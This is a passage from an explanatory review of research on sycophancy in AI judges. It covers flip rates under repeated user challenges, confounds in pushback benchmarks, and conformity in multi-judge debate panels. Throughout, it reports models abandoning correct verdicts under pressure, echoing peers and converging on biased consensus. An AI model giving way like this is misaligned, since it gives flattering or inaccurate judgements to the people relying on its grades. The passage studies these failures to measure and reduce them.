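With the averages for full reasoning, the break-even accuracy is about 60 per cent. A judge that was right half the time would improve to about 61 per cent, but one that was right 80 per cent of the time would fall to about 57 per cent. For side-by-side judgement, the break-even accuracy is higher, about 64 per cent, because the models told right counter-arguments from wrong ones slightly better in that setting. These figures assume that adoption rates would be the same on easier questions, which is doubtful because Kim and Khashabi used only questions on which models disagreed.

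Kim and Khashabi recommend starting a new session and presenting the disagreement as an evaluation task. In grading, this would mean giving both answers and the objection to a new judge that has not already given a verdict and is not replying to a user.

### Repeated challenges

Multiple-choice questions are only a stand-in for grading. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta challenged nine models working as judges, from the GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 families. The 14 grading tasks drew on six datasets covering safety, toxic language, the detection of AI-written text, and answers to political questions. The tasks used different rubrics, each with a yes-or-no and a 1-to-5 version.

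After the first verdict, the judge faced up to ten challenges. Four conditions used scripted challenges: mild doubt, a counter-argument, an appeal to expert authority, and a false claim that other reviewers disagreed. A fifth condition mixed these. In the sixth, another model wrote each challenge in response to what the judge had just said. On the 1-to-5 scale, a verdict counted as a flip only if it moved at least two points.

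| Challenge | Yes-or-no, after 1 | Yes-or-no, after 10 | Graded, after 1 | Graded, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counter-argument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Claimed consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixture | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

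The researchers report that yes-or-no verdicts flip at the first challenge or never, while graded verdicts drift. Their description of yes-or-no verdicts fits counter-arguments and appeals to authority, for which the flip rate after one challenge was about four-fifths of the rate after ten. It fits mild doubt and the adaptive persuader less well, since the effect of both roughly doubled by the end. Counting only shifts of at least two points as flips also makes graded verdicts look steadier at first, because a move from 4 to 3 doesn't count. A graded scale therefore does little to protect a judge in a long exchange with a skilled persuader.

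The paper's headline flip rates, which are higher than some of those in the table, are 25 to 71 per cent of verdicts for static pushback and 62 to 91 per cent for the adaptive persuader. These ranges match the differences between tasks when results are averaged over the judges, and the first range is for claimed consensus on yes-or-no tasks. In the persuader's higher figures, a verdict may be counted as changed if any of the three models that played this role succeeded. The judges also differed widely. Averaged over all six types of challenge, Grok 4.1 with reasoning changed 19 per cent of its verdicts and GPT-5 changed 58 per cent.

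Ordinary instability explains only a minority of these changes. When the researchers repeated the question, added random characters to the prompt or swapped the order of two arguments, the judges changed only 2 to 9 per cent of their verdicts on average. Stability in these tests also does not predict firmness under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge, changing 2 per cent of its verdicts in these tests, but it changed 44 per cent under sustained pressure.

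The researchers selected difficult items, which raised the flip rates somewhat. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety collections, flip rates for the first five types of challenge were 5.3 to 12.7 points lower, but the adaptive persuader was just as successful. Disagreement among the nine judges before any challenge was the best predictor of which verdicts would flip.

Five of the six collections had correct labels. Under the first five types of challenge, 56 to 63 per cent of flips moved away from the correct label. With the adaptive persuader, 70 per cent did. The researchers conclude that sycophancy consistently outweighs accurate reassessment.

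That conclusion depends on how accurate the judges were at the start. The challenges always opposed the judge's first verdict, so they pushed a correct judge towards a mistake. If a judge is right on 60 per cent of yes-or-no items and flips regardless of correctness, 60 per cent of its flips will be harmful. A figure of 56 to 63 per cent could therefore come from judges that were right about 60 per cent of the time on difficult items and had no bias towards wrong verdicts. The damage to the grades is the same either way, but to show that reassessment was worse than chance, the experimenters would need to compare the flip rates of right and wrong verdicts, as Kim and Khashabi did.

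### Observers and participants

A judge may also respond differently when an argument is addressed to it. Chen, Chen and Li tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite objections and mark the replies that change their minds. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, read one reply at a time. In one version, the model played the poster and decided whether the reply had changed its view. In the other, it was an observer and predicted whether the poster's view would change.

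All eight models were more resistant to persuasion as observers than as the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most. As the poster, it accepted replies that had failed to persuade the real person in 37.6 per cent of all cases, and rejected successful ones in 8.0 per cent. As an observer, it accepted failed replies in 8.6 per cent of cases and rejected successful ones in 38.2 per cent. Since half the replies had succeeded, it must have accepted about 80 per cent of all replies as the poster and about 20 per cent as an observer.

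More resistance did not make this model more accurate. Its errors totalled 45.6 per cent in the first version and 46.8 per cent in the second. The model also answers a different question in each version, since an observer may think an argument is excellent and still expect a stubborn stranger to reject it. The result is a reason to test whether an objection has less effect on a grading model when the prompt presents it as part of someone else's exchange, and whether the model then also ignores good objections.

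### Arguments against a position already held

The quality of an argument may matter more once a model has taken a position. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) simulated users who discussed 38 topics, from evolution to the death penalty, with 13 AI assistants in Brazilian Portuguese over five turns. The researchers varied the quality of the arguments by having Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the smaller Sabiazinho-4 play the user.

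| Simulated user | Won over an assistant that had been neutral | Reversed an assistant that had taken a side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 59.3% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 77.3% | 58.6% |

The strongest user did 6.3 points better than the weakest against neutral assistants, and 12.4 points better against assistants that already held a position. Nogueira and colleagues infer that a weak argument is enough to persuade an assistant with no opinion, but that changing an existing opinion takes a better one. This is plausible, but each user had only 110 conversations with neutral assistants and about 200 with committed ones, so chance could explain why the two differences are unequal. The topics also differed between the two conditions, and the researchers varied which model argued rather than varying the arguments directly.

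If the pattern holds, a weak objection should be less likely to sway a judge that has already given a verdict than one that has not yet decided. The judge would still be vulnerable, since even the weakest user reversed 58.6 per cent of the positions. Some assistants were much firmer: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking gave way in only 6 to 27 per cent of these conversations, whichever model argued against them.

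The median assistant mirrored the user on 50 per cent of topics when the user declared a side and asked for the assistant's opinion, and on 78.9 per cent when the user argued a side without ever asking for an opinion. An objection to a grade is usually more like the second case.

### Two confounds in pushback tests

Flip rates also depend on details of the test that are unrelated to sycophancy. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found two such confounds in the SycEval benchmark (Fanous and colleagues, 2025). A confound varies along with the factor under study, so the result reflects both.

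SycEval compares objections made after the model has answered with objections placed in the original question. On mathematics problems, it reports more sycophancy for the early objections (61.75 per cent) than for the late ones (56.52 per cent), and attributes the difference to timing. But at the two weakest of its four strengths of objection, the early and late versions also differ in content, because the early one names an answer while the late one says only that the model is wrong.

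Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, a late objection that names an answer. They measured the follow rate, which is how often the model gives the answer the user asserted. If $E$ is the follow rate for early objections, $L$ for late ones and $L_n$ for late ones that name an answer, then

$$E - L = (E - L_n) + (L_n - L)$$

For Qwen2.5-3B on multiple-choice questions, early objections seemed 31.4 points more effective than late ones, but only because they named an answer. Naming an answer added 45.7 points. With naming held constant, early objections were 14.3 points less effective than late ones.

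The researchers ran this comparison on five model-task combinations, using Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Naming raised the follow rate in all five, by 14.1 to 48.9 points, and the effect of timing reversed in three. These are small open models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger ones. But the fault is in the benchmark's templates, so it affects any model the benchmark tests.

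Part of the naming effect arises because a model told only that it is wrong can choose among several other options, and the follow rate counts just one of them. In a pairwise comparison without ties, rejecting one answer implies choosing the other, so naming the preferred answer should matter less. Naming matters again in scoring, where a judge told "that score is too high" still has to pick a new number.

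A higher follow rate can also mean that the model corrects more of its mistakes. Naming an answer made Qwen2.5-3B give up correct answers more often, 43.5 per cent of the time instead of 18.5. But when the model had started out wrong and the user named the right answer, it adopted that answer 77.8 per cent of the time, compared with 12.1 per cent when the user named nothing. Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting these two rates separately, because a combined rate also depends on how many questions the model got wrong at the start.

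The second confound is where the formatting instruction appears. Benchmarks often require a brief or single-letter reply so that a program can read the answer. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the objection to the original question. On 36 shared questions, the move raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave in to the objection by 19.0 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by 7.8 points. Each change alone is weak evidence, but the difference between the two was statistically significant. The placement of this instruction could therefore change how a benchmark ranks two models.

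The instructions in that test also differed slightly in wording. In a second test, with free-form answers, the researchers moved the instruction without changing its wording. Llama-3.1-8B then gave way 5.1 points less often, and Qwen3-4B hardly changed. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama's median reply was one character when the instruction came with the objection and 284 characters when it came with the question. The short replies may explain why Llama gave way more often when the instruction came with the objection, since a one-letter answer leaves no room to examine the objection in writing.

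This also affects how to read Kim and Khashabi's comparison. Their formal rebuttals ended with an instruction to reply in a fixed format, but their examples of casual rebuttals do not, so the gap between 84.5 and 56.1 per cent cannot be attributed to tone alone.

### Newer models

Huang and Zhang's experiment avoids several of these problems. They had eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, label 240 short moral stories "wrong" or "acceptable". Each run with an objection had an otherwise identical control without one. Some objections asserted the opposite verdict, and others disputed the model's verdict without naming another. The table gives the increase in flips over the control, in percentage points, for four of the models.

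| Model | User asserts the opposite, fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A model's response to one kind of objection barely predicts its response to the other. Across ten of the models (GPT-6 Astra joined too late for this analysis), the average correlation between their rankings on the two objections was −0.01. There were only two possible verdicts, so disputing one implied the other. The difference therefore can't be due only to one objection not naming the preferred answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similar split among small models. Pushback without content was the least effective kind of pressure on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, but it moved Llama-3.1-8B about as often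 as a stated wrong opinion did.

Objections had much more effect when the model was already unsure. Huang and Zhang estimated uncertainty by asking for each verdict 21 times beforehand. A fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on the uncertain stories than on those where all 21 verdicts had agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict almost every time on its ten most uncertain stories. Claude Opus 5 was the exception and kept its verdict even when it was unsure. A test of mostly clear cases will therefore underestimate how easily a user can change a close grade, much as it underestimates position bias.

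Pressure also made many of the models more likely to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question was. A judge asked "Is this essay acceptable?" may therefore seem stricter under pressure when it is only more likely to say "no". Asking "Is this essay unacceptable?" half the time helps to reveal this.

Huang and Zhang also gave six models arithmetic problems with known answers. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and corrected itself, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without any visible work. When a user confidently asserted the opposite, Haiku abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. A flip rate alone would not distinguish between Sonnet's corrections and Haiku's unexplained changes.

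The most recent models still give way in longer conversations. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press eight models over five messages in 390 everyday scenarios, such as asking for support in blaming a colleague without evidence. Another model checked each conversation for sycophancy, including changes of position, unearned praise and one-sided use of evidence. With an ordinary prompt, failure rates ranged from 26.2 per cent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the failures the checker cited, 94 per cent came after the model's first reply, so a single-exchange test would have missed most of them.

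Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent. It also made most of the models colder towards users who had shared their feelings, but warmth matters less when a model is judging answers.

A more serious risk in grading is that such an instruction makes a judge reject valid objections. Pulipaka and colleagues included scenarios in which the user supplied good evidence, and every model updated its view, with or without the instruction. But these scenarios may have been too easy to reveal stubbornness, and none of them asked a model to defend a grade. Before using the instruction with a judge, a developer should test it on both valid and invalid objections.

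## Why judges give way to one another

Judges in a discussion face objections from one another instead of from a user, and a concession in one round can look like evidence in the next.

Suppose three judges compare the two answers about stale bread, all writing at the same time in each round. Working alone, judge A correctly picks Answer 1, while B and C pick Answer 2. In the first round of discussion, A reads that B and C disagree and switches to Answer 2 without finding anything wrong with Answer 1. In the second round, B and C read that A now agrees with them, which looks like independent support even though A only copied their view. If the prompt shows only the latest round, as it does in some systems, the judges no longer see any argument for Answer 1 and may spend the remaining rounds refining their reasons for the wrong verdict.

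### Early agreement between models

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied this process in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, using models that answer multiple-choice questions rather than grade answers. They define sycophancy between models as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the model's role in the discussion. Participants are supposed to keep an accurate position when others disagree, and judges are supposed to assess the arguments rather than simply echo the most polished or confident one.

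The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B in two structures. In the first, which resembles a panel of judges, two or three models answered separately, then read one another's solutions and revised their answers over five rounds. A majority vote decided the final answer. In the second, a separate Qwen3-32B judge read the debate and had to pick one of the debaters' answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two question sets, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA.

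| Models | MMLU-Pro: best model alone | MMLU-Pro: peers only | MMLU-Pro: with a judge | CommonsenseQA: best model alone | CommonsenseQA: peers only | CommonsenseQA: with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.46 | 66.60 | 71.10 | 85.50 | 83.62 | 86.65 |
| Two Llama | 62.90 | 62.00 | 65.60 | 85.01 | 83.70 | 85.25 |
| Qwen and Llama | 66.46 | 65.80 | 72.30 | 85.50 | 81.00 | 86.49 |
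| Three Qwen | 66.46 | 72.10 | 72.80 | 85.50 | 85.59 | 86.08 |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.46 | 73.00 | 74.20 | 85.50 | 85.91 | 86.65 |

Two peers debating without a judge did worse than the better model alone in five of six tests, perhaps partly because two peers who still disagree at the end have no majority. Every arrangement with a judge did better than a single model, and three peers without a judge usually did too. Yao and colleagues' conclusion that sycophancy makes debate less accurate than a single model therefore applies mainly to two peers without a judge.

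The researchers also measured what they call disagreement collapse. Among questions on which the models first disagreed and at least one was right, they counted how often the debate ended without everyone agreeing on the right answer. On CommonsenseQA this happened in 80 to 86 per cent of cases with two peers and 43 to 52 per cent with three. The name is a little misleading because the count includes debates that ended in disagreement. Three peers who finish two to one for the right answer count as a collapse, even though their vote is correct. In debates with a judge, only a wrong final choice counts, so the rates with and without a judge are not comparable.

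### A sycophancy score from another model

Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy by having GPT-5-mini read the dialogue and score each participant from 0 to 100. GPT-5-mini was instructed to judge whether the participant changed its response to match the others without reasoning independently. Scores up to 20 mean the participant reasoned independently, and scores above 80 mean it only echoed the others. GPT-5-mini gave no explanation for its scores.

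On CommonsenseQA, participants with higher scores also abandoned right answers more often during disagreements, with a correlation of 0.902. Judges with higher scores made more wrong final choices, with a correlation of 0.639. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that superficial agreement causes the collapse.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the two measures overlap. A model that abandons a right answer for a peer's wrong one ends up matching the peer, and GPT-5-mini checks for the same match. The judge's scoring prompt also covers whether the decision rested on "correct reasoning", so a judge may score as more sycophantic simply because it chose wrongly.

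The score also can't show why a model changed its answer, including whether it was persuaded or simply gave in. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and the participants had at most 100 words in which to show independent thought. A high score is still useful for finding replies that look like echoes.

### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao and colleagues then used eight system prompts to set how agreeable each model was. Level 1, the "troublemaker", puts accuracy and honesty first, even if that means disagreeing. Level 8, the "peacemaker", is a self-described sycophant whose main goal is to please the other agents. The troublemaker's prompt never tells it to oppose anyone, so it is independent rather than contrary. The critic in Ma and colleagues' experiments was closer to a real troublemaker because it was encouraged to disagree.

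The researchers tried every combination of levels, and also no persona. On CommonsenseQA, the accuracy of two Qwen models ranged from 81.98 per cent, when both were peacemakers, to 83.87 per cent. Without personas it was 83.62 per cent, so the best combination added only about three correct answers out of some 1,200 questions. The accuracy of Qwen and Llama together ranged from 78.95 to 82.06 per cent. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, for Llama and Qwen on MMLU-Pro.

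The paper recommends mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, because a debate needs both disagreement and a model that will change its answer. A mix did best when one Llama and two Qwen models discussed CommonsenseQA, but when one Llama debated one Qwen on the same questions, two troublemakers did best. The researchers also used the same questions to choose the best of up to 81 combinations and to report accuracy. The highest of 81 scores is partly due to luck, so the recommended mix needs to be tested on new questions. The warning against pairing two very agreeable models is better supported, because the worst results generally came from highly agreeable participants.

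Changing the judge's persona made little difference. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed at about 86 to 87 per cent in the settings where one Llama debated one or two Qwen models. Yao and colleagues conclude that a judge's agreeableness hardly matters, but their debate structure gave it little chance to affect the result. When the debaters already agreed, the judge had only one answer to pick, and when they disagreed, an instruction to please them favoured neither side. Agreeableness could matter more when a judge has already given its own verdict and then meets a reviewer who disagrees.

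Sycophancy scores were usually lowest in the first round and rose as the discussion went on, so the paper recommends stopping after two or three rounds. Scores were also higher among copies of one model than in groups of different models, and higher with two participants than with three.

### Weighing a verdict against a peer's

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, offer a mathematical account of a single concession. It treats a model's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The model's chance of giving an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. In each round, the model reads its own previous answer and a peer's, and adds something to the weight of each:

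$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{t-1} + w_{\text{own}}\,e_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{peer}}\,e_{\text{peer}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the list of belief weights, and each $e$ marks which answer receives the addition. The amounts $w_{\text{own}}$ and $w_{\text{peer}}$ depend on who gave the answer. When the two answers differ, the chances of adopting the peer's answer and of keeping the model's own are

$$P(\text{adopt}) = \frac{\alpha_{\text{peer}} + w_{\text{peer}}}{\text{new total}}, \qquad P(\text{keep}) = \frac{\alpha_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{own}}}{\text{new total}}$$

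where $\alpha_{\text{peer}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{own}}$ are the old weights of the two answers. Choi and colleagues call these chances conformity and obstinacy.

Suppose a judge starts with a weight of 6 on Answer 1 and 4 on Answer 2, which gives it a 60 per cent chance of choosing Answer 1. It chooses Answer 1, and its peer chooses Answer 2.

| How the judge treats the two verdicts | Added to its own | Added to the peer's | New weights | Chance of keeping Answer 1 | Chance of adopting Answer 2 |
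|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 3 | 3 | 9 and 7 | 56% | 44% |
| Defers to the peer | 1 | 5 | 7 and 9 | 44% | 56% |
| Stubborn | 5 | 1 | 11 and 5 | 69% | 31% |

The same formula describes both giving way and stubbornness. They differ only in which verdict gets the larger addition. The deferential judge is now more likely than not to choose Answer 2, even though its initial belief in Answer 1 was stronger and it may have received no new information about either answer.

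Subtracting the chance of keeping from the chance of adopting gives

$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{\text{new total}}$$

The first bracket is the difference in belief, and the second is the bias due to identity. For the deferential judge, $\Delta$ is 0.125. It would be −0.125 with equal additions, so identity bias raises it by 0.25.

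In this model, firm beliefs should be harder to change. If the deferential judge had started with 60 and 40 instead of 6 and 4, its chance of keeping Answer 1 would still be about 58 per cent. Huang and Zhang likewise found that objections had much more effect on models that were already unsure. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on multiple-choice questions and found a different pattern. When an objection named an alternative, most finished models gave up firm answers about as often as loosely held ones.

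The formula also does not account for the quality of an argument. A peer's vote adds the same amount whether the peer mentions the sealed bag or gives no reason. The model can therefore separate the effect of a peer's identity from that of prior belief, but it cannot distinguish a judge who was persuaded from one who gave in. Choi and colleagues suggest adding argument quality as a possible extension.

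### Removing the names

If identity causes the bias, hiding it should make the two additions equal. Choi and colleagues' standard prompt shows a model its "most recent opinion" and then the opinions of "other agents". Their anonymised prompt labels them all "agent opinions" and puts them in random order. They compared the prompts on four sets of questions with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS-20B. Each discussion had five copies of one model, and each copy saw one peer's opinion.

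Removing the labels changed Qwen2.5-32B's behaviour on medical questions the most. With labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 80.0 per cent of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2 per cent. Without them, the figures were 51.2 and 48.8 per cent. Removing the labels reduced the lean towards the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. In the other two, both with Mistral, the labels had made the model lean towards its own answer.

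Some of these effects are too small to mean much. A copy cannot tell from the anonymised prompt which answer is its own, so $\Delta$ should average zero there. Its size still reached 0.157 in two cases, presumably by chance. Eleven of the 20 label effects were 0.2 or larger, and the other nine were below 0.157.

The anonymised prompt changed more than the names. The standard prompt always put the model's own answer before the peer's, and Zhang and colleagues found that later views can have more influence. The closing instruction to "consider these agents' opinions" also referred only to the peer in the standard prompt, but to both answers in the anonymised one. Keeping the labels while shuffling the order would show how much of the effect comes from identity.

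For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, anonymisation reduced harmful adoption by 64.3 per cent and beneficial adoption by only 14.9 per cent. Yet accuracy after the final vote hardly changed on any question set for the three models that Choi and colleagues report. Deference can make an individual copy's answer worse without changing the number of correct answers. If one copy is right and the other wrong, and each adopts the other's answer, there is still one correct answer. Hiding the names prevents this swap but adds no new information about the question.

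The label effect grew in the second round, which fits the rise in sycophancy scores that Yao and colleagues reported. It was smaller when the five copies played different roles, such as doctor and mathematician. Even with labels, the models showed no special deference to the doctor. But the doctor was no more accurate than a general assistant, so the test could not measure how much useful deference to a real expert anonymisation would remove.

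A grading system could use the same method by showing a judge its own review and another judge's without saying who wrote which. This would be easy to try, but all of Choi and colleagues' evidence comes from question answering. If the judges run on different models, a judge might also recognise its own review by its style.

### When a panel settles on a shared bias

A concession affects more than one verdict when several judges read one another. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model from physics, where it describes how the atoms in a magnet line up. For judges choosing between two answers, code each vote as +1 or −1 and let $m$ be the average. An $m$ of 0 is an even split, and 1 or −1 is unanimity. In simplified notation, the next round's average is

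$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{\lambda z\,m_t + h + b}{T}\right) + \text{noise}$$

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Here $\lambda$ is conformity, $z$ is the number of peers each judge sees, $h$ is the influence of the task itself, such as real quality, and $b$ is a bias the judges share. $T$ is the sampling temperature, and raising it makes the models' choices more random.

Near an even split, each round multiplies the group's lean by about $\lambda z/T$. A chance majority fades if this number is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For example, if 60 per cent of a large panel favours Answer 2 and neither quality nor bias affects the votes, then with $\lambda z/T = 0.5$ support falls to 55 per cent after one round and about 52 per cent after two. With $\lambda z/T = 2$, it rises to 69, 82 and then 93 per cent. Above 1, even a slight shared bias can decide which side wins.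 In panels of three to ten judges, the change from fading to growing is gradual because single votes matter more.

Under this formula, conformity strengthens the judges' leaning whether it is right or wrong. If quality influences the judges more than bias does, conformity leads the panel to the better answer. Discussion is dangerous when the judges share a bias that is stronger than their ability to see the difference in quality, which is most likely when the answers are close in quality.

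Okawa's main experiments used choices with no right answer, such as picking between two neutral symbols. Groups were more likely to settle on one option at low temperature, and less likely when each model saw fewer peers. But copies of a biased model can agree without influencing one another. In one test, models assigned jobs to a man or a woman. The fitted conformity of the GPT models was below zero, so any agreement among them came from their shared bias.

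The theory predicts that mixed groups resist because their members respond differently to the same majority. Some give way to a small majority while others hold out, and their biases may point in opposite directions. In groups of three copies of the same model, the final $m$ ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 as Okawa pushed the models towards one option or the other. In groups with one each of GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2. Some of this narrowing would occur without discussion, since the average of three different models lies between their extremes.

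### The test on AI grading

Okawa also ran the model on real grading. Panels of six judges, either all GPT-3.5 or all GPT-4, compared 148 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. Each pair had one answer by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4. The judges chose separately and then revised their choices over seven rounds. Okawa measured the judges' tendency to choose their own model's answer (self-preference) and their agreement with human annotators.

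At temperatures below 0.5, the panels settled on a biased consensus within one or two rounds and agreed less with people. This was clearest with GPT-3.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. At higher temperatures, the panels were less likely to settle on a biased consensus early. It is harder to interpret a GPT-4 panel that favours GPT-4's answers, because those answers may actually be better. A position bias could also be mistaken for self-preference unless each model's answers appeared equally often in each position.

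The judges in this test saw one another's choices but not the reasons for them, so a judge that switched because of what it saw was giving way to the votes alone. The result does not show what happens when judges can read a good argument.

Okawa then tested a mixed panel of ten judges, with two at each of five temperatures from 1.3 to 1.7. Compared with single-temperature panels, it showed less self-preference and agreed more with people. The judges differed only in temperature, so this isn't direct evidence that a panel of different models grades better. Raising the temperature may stop a panel from locking in, but it also makes each judge less likely to repeat its own verdict.

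### Evidence for the proposed causes

One common explanation is that people reward agreeable replies, so models trained on their preferences learn to be agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that such training increases sycophancy if agreeable replies are overrepresented among those with high rewards. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of preference training on three families of small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3). The training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After the earlier stage, in which they learned to imitate example replies, the models were already about as sycophantic as the finished versions.

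Yao, Parihar and colleagues found that even models with no such training deferred to a claim in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Models dropped an answer after a plain objection mostly once they had received later training. However, Yang and colleagues found that when rebuttals included reasons and citations, base models without that later training abandoned right answers more often than the finished models did. Training in general is therefore a likely cause of deference, but these experiments don't support blaming preference training alone. They all tested question answering or advice, and the claims came from users or other named speakers instead of fellow judges.

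There is more direct evidence that instructions make judges give way, because researchers can change the instructions while keeping the model fixed. Xu, Hooi and Qiao changed a model's influence by prompting for agreeableness, and in Song and colleagues' study the strict role dominated the actual grades. Even supposedly neutral prompts encourage judges to change their answers. Okawa, for example, told the judges to "revise and improve" theirs based on others' opinions, so some of the conformity may have been obedience. Measuring the effect of an instruction to reach consensus would require running the same panel with and without it, which none of these experiments did.

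The number of peers matters less consistently than Okawa's formula implies. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten peers often moved a model no more than five did, and sometimes less. The answer the peers proposed made a larger difference. Models readily adopted an answer close to their own output but almost never a distant one. Choi and colleagues also found a smaller label effect with four opposing peers than with one, although their measure excludes any influence the extra votes have when unlabelled.

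Who the peers are can also matter. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3 per cent of the time without group labels, 16.7 per cent when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6 per cent when they belonged to another. Even arbitrary groups called Blue and Green had an effect. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the unlabelled rate to 6.7 per cent and removed most of the group effect. These questions had one right answer, but in grading, step-by-step reasoning had made GPT-4.1 more sensitive to an earlier score on a summary.

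Capability gaps have the weakest support as an explanation for why judges give way. Stronger judges tended to hold their opinions in Li and colleagues' study, but newer comparisons do not show the same pattern. In the simulated social situations of *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), GPT-4o-mini was the least capable model and conformed least, at 64 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 92 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that 8 per cent of Qwen3.5-4B agents gave in to their peers, compared with 39 per cent for the larger Qwen3.6-27B. In Ma and colleagues' grading tests, debate reduced the consistency of weaker judges and also of DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest.

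These figures compare different models, but they don't isolate the effect of the gap in ability between a judge and its reviewer. To test that effect, an experimenter would keep the judge and the reviewer's text the same and change only what the judge is told about the reviewer's ability. Until someone does this with grading tasks, a developer cannot assume that a stronger judge will keep its verdict, and has to measure how often each model gives way.

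## Telling capitulation from persuasion

An experimenter can separate persuasion from capitulation by rerunning a judge with its peers' reasons removed or replaced. The table lists six versions of the rerun.

| What the judge sees before it answers again | What follows if it flips as often as in the real discussion |
|---|---|
| Nothing from its peers | The peers made no difference |
| Its peers' real verdicts, without reasons | The reasons were unnecessary |
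| Random verdicts from invented peers | The votes did not need to carry any information about the answers |
| A verdict with empty or irrelevant reasoning | Any text resembling an argument was enough |
| A verdict with specific but wrong reasoning | The argument did not have to be right |
| A verdict with sound reasoning | The argument may have persuaded the judge, provided it flips less often in the other versions |

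In the discussion about stale bread, judge A switched to Answer 1 after judge B pointed out that bread goes stale even in a sealed bag. An experimenter could replay that turn, replacing B's remark with its vote alone, the result of a coin toss, or a bare statement that Answer 1 suits the question well. B could also give a false reason for the same choice, such as that cold air hardens starch because it holds more oxygen. If A switches after reading about the sealed bag but rarely does in the other versions, the argument persuaded it.

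One replay is not enough, because judges vary from run to run. Suppose a judge flips in 10 per cent of cases when it sees no peers, 25 per cent when it sees only votes, 27 per cent with empty reasoning and 50 per cent with sound reasoning. Of every 50 flips in the full discussion, roughly 10 would have happened without peers, 15 were due to the votes, 2 to the appearance of an argument and 23 to the argument's content. This subtraction assumes that showing a judge more of the discussion never stops it from flipping, which is false for some models.

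### Seven judges grading code

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) ran several of these versions on a panel of seven AI judges, each from a different provider: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-max, GLM-5-Turbo, Kimi-K2.6 and Doubao-Seed-1.6. The judges read 600 solutions to programming problems and labelled each one correct or incorrect. Running each solution through a full set of tests showed which labels were right.

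The judges first worked alone. In each of three later rounds, every judge read the other six judges' latest verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, without names and in random order, then gave its own verdict again. Shu dropped a solution if any judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which left 291 with a complete record.

| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Verdicts changed since the last round | Accuracy of the majority |
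|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 39.5% | – | 91.8% |
| Discussion, round 1 | 95.2% | 11.78% | 92.4% |
| Discussion, round 2 | 98.6% | 0.74% | 92.4% |
| Discussion, round 3 | 99.3% | 0.10% | 92.4% |

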